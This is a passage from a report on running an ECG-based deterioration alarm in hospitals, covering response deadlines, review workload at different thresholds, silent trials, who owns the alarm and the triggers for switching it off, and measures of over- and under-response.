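The same reasoning supports some automatic orders. A repeat ECG or an extra set of vital signs is cheap and almost harmless, and the result helps whoever reviews the alarm. Sending unanswered alarms to a second recipient after 15 minutes is also far cheaper than automatic transfer to an ICU bed. It would solve the problem that supporters of automatic transfer might raise, which is that *D* becomes enormous at a hospital where alarms go unanswered for a day.

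### Answering the alarm for the 71-year-old

The table assigns each decision to someone with the authority to make it. The times assume that the alarm sounds at 14:00.

| Task | Person | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Take vital signs and check how she looks | Ward nurse | 14:15 |
| Examine her, compare the ECGs and check her blood results | Surgical doctor on call | 15:00 |
| Decide whether to ask for a cardiology consultation | Surgical doctor on call, after speaking to the attending surgeon or the senior surgeon covering | After the examination |
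| Accept or decline her for the ICU | ICU physician, after seeing her and speaking to her and the surgical team | Only if the surgical team asks |
| Take over if nobody accepts the alarm | Senior surgical doctor on duty, then the rapid response team | 14:15, then 14:30 |
| Record the reason for declining | Whoever declines: the surgical doctor for no change in care, or the cardiologist or ICU physician for a refused request | Before closing the alarm or request |

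The nurse does not have to wait for the doctor if the patient looks seriously ill. If the patient's vital signs meet the hospital's usual criteria for a rapid response call, the nurse makes the call and the deadlines no longer apply.

Some hospitals already have time limits like these. Allowah's *Between The Flags Clinical Emergency Response System* (2023) covers an Australian children's hospital, where the nurse in charge must contact the on-call doctor within 30 minutes of observations in the "yellow zone". A nurse must activate a rapid response if they can't reach the doctor in that time, or if the child's observations enter the more serious "red zone" while they wait. The rule applies to children whose measurements are already abnormal, so 30 minutes is probably strict enough for an adult whose only warning sign is a worrying ECG score.

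If the doctor finds the woman comfortable, with normal blood pressure and an ECG unchanged from last year's, the doctor writes "Examined, stable, ECG unchanged", tells the attending surgeon after the operation, and leaves her on the ward. If she is pale, with a fast pulse and a falling hemoglobin, she may be bleeding internally, so the doctor calls the rapid response team and the surgeon. A cardiologist would be the wrong specialist to call first, although the original line recommended one.

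### Can staff keep up?

Suppose a hospital records 200 ECGs a day and the software flags 9 percent of them. If each of the 18 alarms takes 10 minutes to review, staff spend three hours a day on reviews.

The next table shows how a different threshold or a suppression rule would change the workload. All the figures are assumed, including the number of patients found. In this example, 40 patients in ten days need prompt help, and a third of the alarms at the 9 percent setting repeat an earlier alarm about the same patient.

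| Rule | Alarms a day | Review time a day | Patients found in ten days, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 9% of ECGs | 18 | 3 hours | 30 |
| Flag 5% | 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 24 |
| Flag 3% | 6 | 1 hour | 18 |
| Flag 9%, with no repeat alarm about a patient for 24 hours | 12 | 2 hours | 29 |

Flagging 5 percent instead of 9 percent saves 80 minutes of review a day, but the hospital misses six more patients in ten days, or one for every two hours or so saved. The suppression rule saves ten hours and misses one extra patient, who got worse during the silent period. In this example, the hospital should suppress repeats before it raises the threshold. It could also let a second alarm through if a new ECG produces a much higher score.

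Repeated alarms are a burden at Duke University Hospital, where software sends deterioration alarms to a nurse's phone. Between late May 2025 and mid-April 2026, it sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays, so nearly two-thirds of the pages concerned a patient it had already flagged during the same stay. These repeats occurred despite a quiet period after each page, which the hospital lengthened from four hours to six. The hospital also stopped pages about patients on comfort care. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports 8.7 pages a day, but the total works out to about 12, so the lower figure may be for the period after these changes. An ECG alarm would probably repeat less often, because it needs a new recording each time.

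Ten minutes per review is optimistic because it covers only a look at the record and a quick visit. A full examination and calls to colleagues might take 30 minutes, for a total of nine hours a day. The work also comes in bursts. If half of the day's alarms arrive between 7 and 9 a.m., someone has to spend 90 minutes of those two hours on reviews, when ward staff are already busy. An automatic cardiology consultation for every alarm would be even less realistic, since 18 consultations at 45 minutes each would take 13.5 hours of specialists' time a day.

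Duke Regional Hospital plans to set its thresholds based on both the model's accuracy and the number of patients its nurses can see. This is sensible, because an alarm that nobody has time to answer doesn't help the patient. But setting thresholds to match staffing can hide a staff shortage. If a hospital chooses a threshold because it has only one nurse available, it should record how many more patients a second nurse would probably have found.

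### Testing, ownership and switching off

Before staff see any alarms, the hospital should run the software silently. In a silent trial, as *AI as an intervention* explains, a model runs in the background without influencing care, and researchers compare its output with what happens to patients. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent trial at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital of a model that predicts how long children with heart disease will stay. Researchers hid its predictions for 1,052 admissions and measured its accuracy each month for half a year. Duke tested its deterioration alarm on patients throughout 2024 before it went live in May 2025. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project in which researchers used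 a silent period to choose the software's settings and prepare its DCB0160 safety case.

How long a silent trial must run depends on the number of alarms. At 18 a day, the hospital would collect 540 in a month. If 20 percent were correct, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 17 to 23 percent. A small hospital with two alarms a day would have only 60, and its interval would run from about 10 to 30 percent, too wide to decide whether the alarm is worth answering. These calculations treat every alarm as a separate patient, so repeats would make the results less precise. An outcome such as death within 90 days takes another three months to observe. *The silent trial* lists other requirements, including AI expertise, a place to store the data and a clinical expert who can secure funding. Small hospitals may have to share the work.

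Local validation should report results separately for each kind of ward and patient group. The threshold needed to catch the same share of sepsis cases differed widely between hospitals, so the supplier's setting is only a starting point. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) summarizes the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's advice, which includes requesting the supplier's data on bias, testing with local data, repeating bias audits and training staff for their roles.

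A silent trial can't show whether anyone will answer the alarm or whether patients will benefit. The hospital can begin to find out by introducing the alarm on a few wards at a time, in random order. This provides a comparison group, as Kaiser's staggered rollout did, and limits the number of patients affected by a serious fault. The researchers should decide in advance to compare deaths at each site separately, which the safety board in the US kidney trial never did.

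Someone also has to look after the alarm once it is running. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reports that hospitals should identify who is responsible for monitoring AI locally. The law firm Katten's *New Joint Commission guidance on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* adds that monitoring should include regular validation, a dashboard, checks of relevant outcomes and a process for reporting errors. A committee can share these jobs, but one named clinician should be responsible for the alarm, with a deputy for nights and holidays. Both need the authority to switch it off without waiting for a meeting.

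The amount of checking should depend on what the alarm can do. *Top Things to Know* (St. Laurent, 2025) summarizes an American Heart Association advisory that recommends matching the intensity of evaluation and monitoring to the level of risk. A reminder to schedule a heart scan before discharge therefore needs less frequent checks than an alarm that summons a rapid response team.

There is little research on monitoring. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found only 18 relevant studies of medical AI after its development, and few of them followed software in live use. They concluded that monitoring is more useful when a hospital links it to specific corrective steps. The rules below make that link, but their limits are judgments that each hospital should adjust.

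| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Messages about the wrong patient, or to staff who are off duty | Switch off immediately |
| A new version of the model, or different ECG machines | Return to silent running until tests are satisfactory |
| 10 or fewer of the last 100 alarms correct | Pause and reconsider the threshold |
| More than 5 of the last 100 alarms without an assessment by the deadline | Add staff or reduce the number of alarms; pause if this continues |
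| More deaths on wards with the alarm than on comparison wards | Independent review within a week, with the power to stop the alarm |

A limit on the share of correct alarms should rarely trigger by chance. If the true share is 20 percent, a batch of 100 alarms will contain 10 or fewer correct ones about 0.6 percent of the time. The death rule is harder to set because small differences in deaths between wards will often be due to chance, so it starts a review rather than an automatic shutdown.

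Switching off an alarm has risks too. Nurses who are used to the alarm may assume that patients are safe because their phones are quiet, so the owner must tell every shift that it is off and remind them of the usual criteria for calling for help. Staff may make the same mistake when the software breaks down. IEC (2020), an amendment to the International Electrotechnical Commission's medical alarm standard, distinguishes systems that guarantee delivery of an alarm from those that only provide information. A hospital should find out which kind it has bought. It can also send a test alarm about a fictitious patient every morning and investigate if nobody receives it.

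### Measuring both kinds of failure

An alarm can fail because staff do too much or too little in response, so one measure is not enough to judge it. Justice Health and Forensic Mental Health Network's *Recognition and Management of Patients who are Deteriorating* (2021), an Australian policy, requires a mix of outcome, process and balancing measures. Balancing measures track problems that an improvement in one area may cause elsewhere.

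| Measure | How to collect it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | Review whether each flagged patient needed a change in care within 24 hours | Too many false alarms |
| Time to review | Record the time from the alarm to the bedside assessment, including alarms nobody answered | Slow or missing responses |
| Reasons for declining | Group the one-line reasons each month | Recurring faults, or doctors who dismiss alarms without looking |
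| Unnecessary escalations | Experienced clinicians judge the consultations and ICU transfers that followed alarms | Overreaction to alarm text |
| Missed cases | Check unexpected ICU transfers, cardiac arrests and deaths with no alarm in the previous day | Too high a threshold, or a software fault |

The first measure is based on whether patients needed care rather than whether they died, so an alarm doesn't count as false when it leads staff to save the 71-year-old from internal bleeding.

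Clinicians who judge escalations should see only what staff knew at the time. Otherwise, an ICU transfer may look unnecessary because the patient turned out to be well. A reviewer should also look at a random sample of patients who had neither an alarm nor an emergency, since some may have needed help without anyone noticing.

A hospital can easily improve one of these measures by making another worse. In the capacity example, flagging 3 percent of ECGs instead of 9 percent would probably raise the share of correct alarms, but the number of missed patients would more than double, from 10 to 22. An average response time can also mislead. If 17 doctors respond in ten minutes and one never responds, the average recorded time is still ten minutes. The hospital should therefore report the slowest responses and the unanswered alarms separately.

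Staff may notice problems that these measures miss. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* lists confidential, de-identified reporting of AI safety events to independent organizations, alongside the hospital's existing reporting system. Near misses are especially worth reporting, because a patient a nurse rescues in time may not appear in counts of deaths or ICU transfers.
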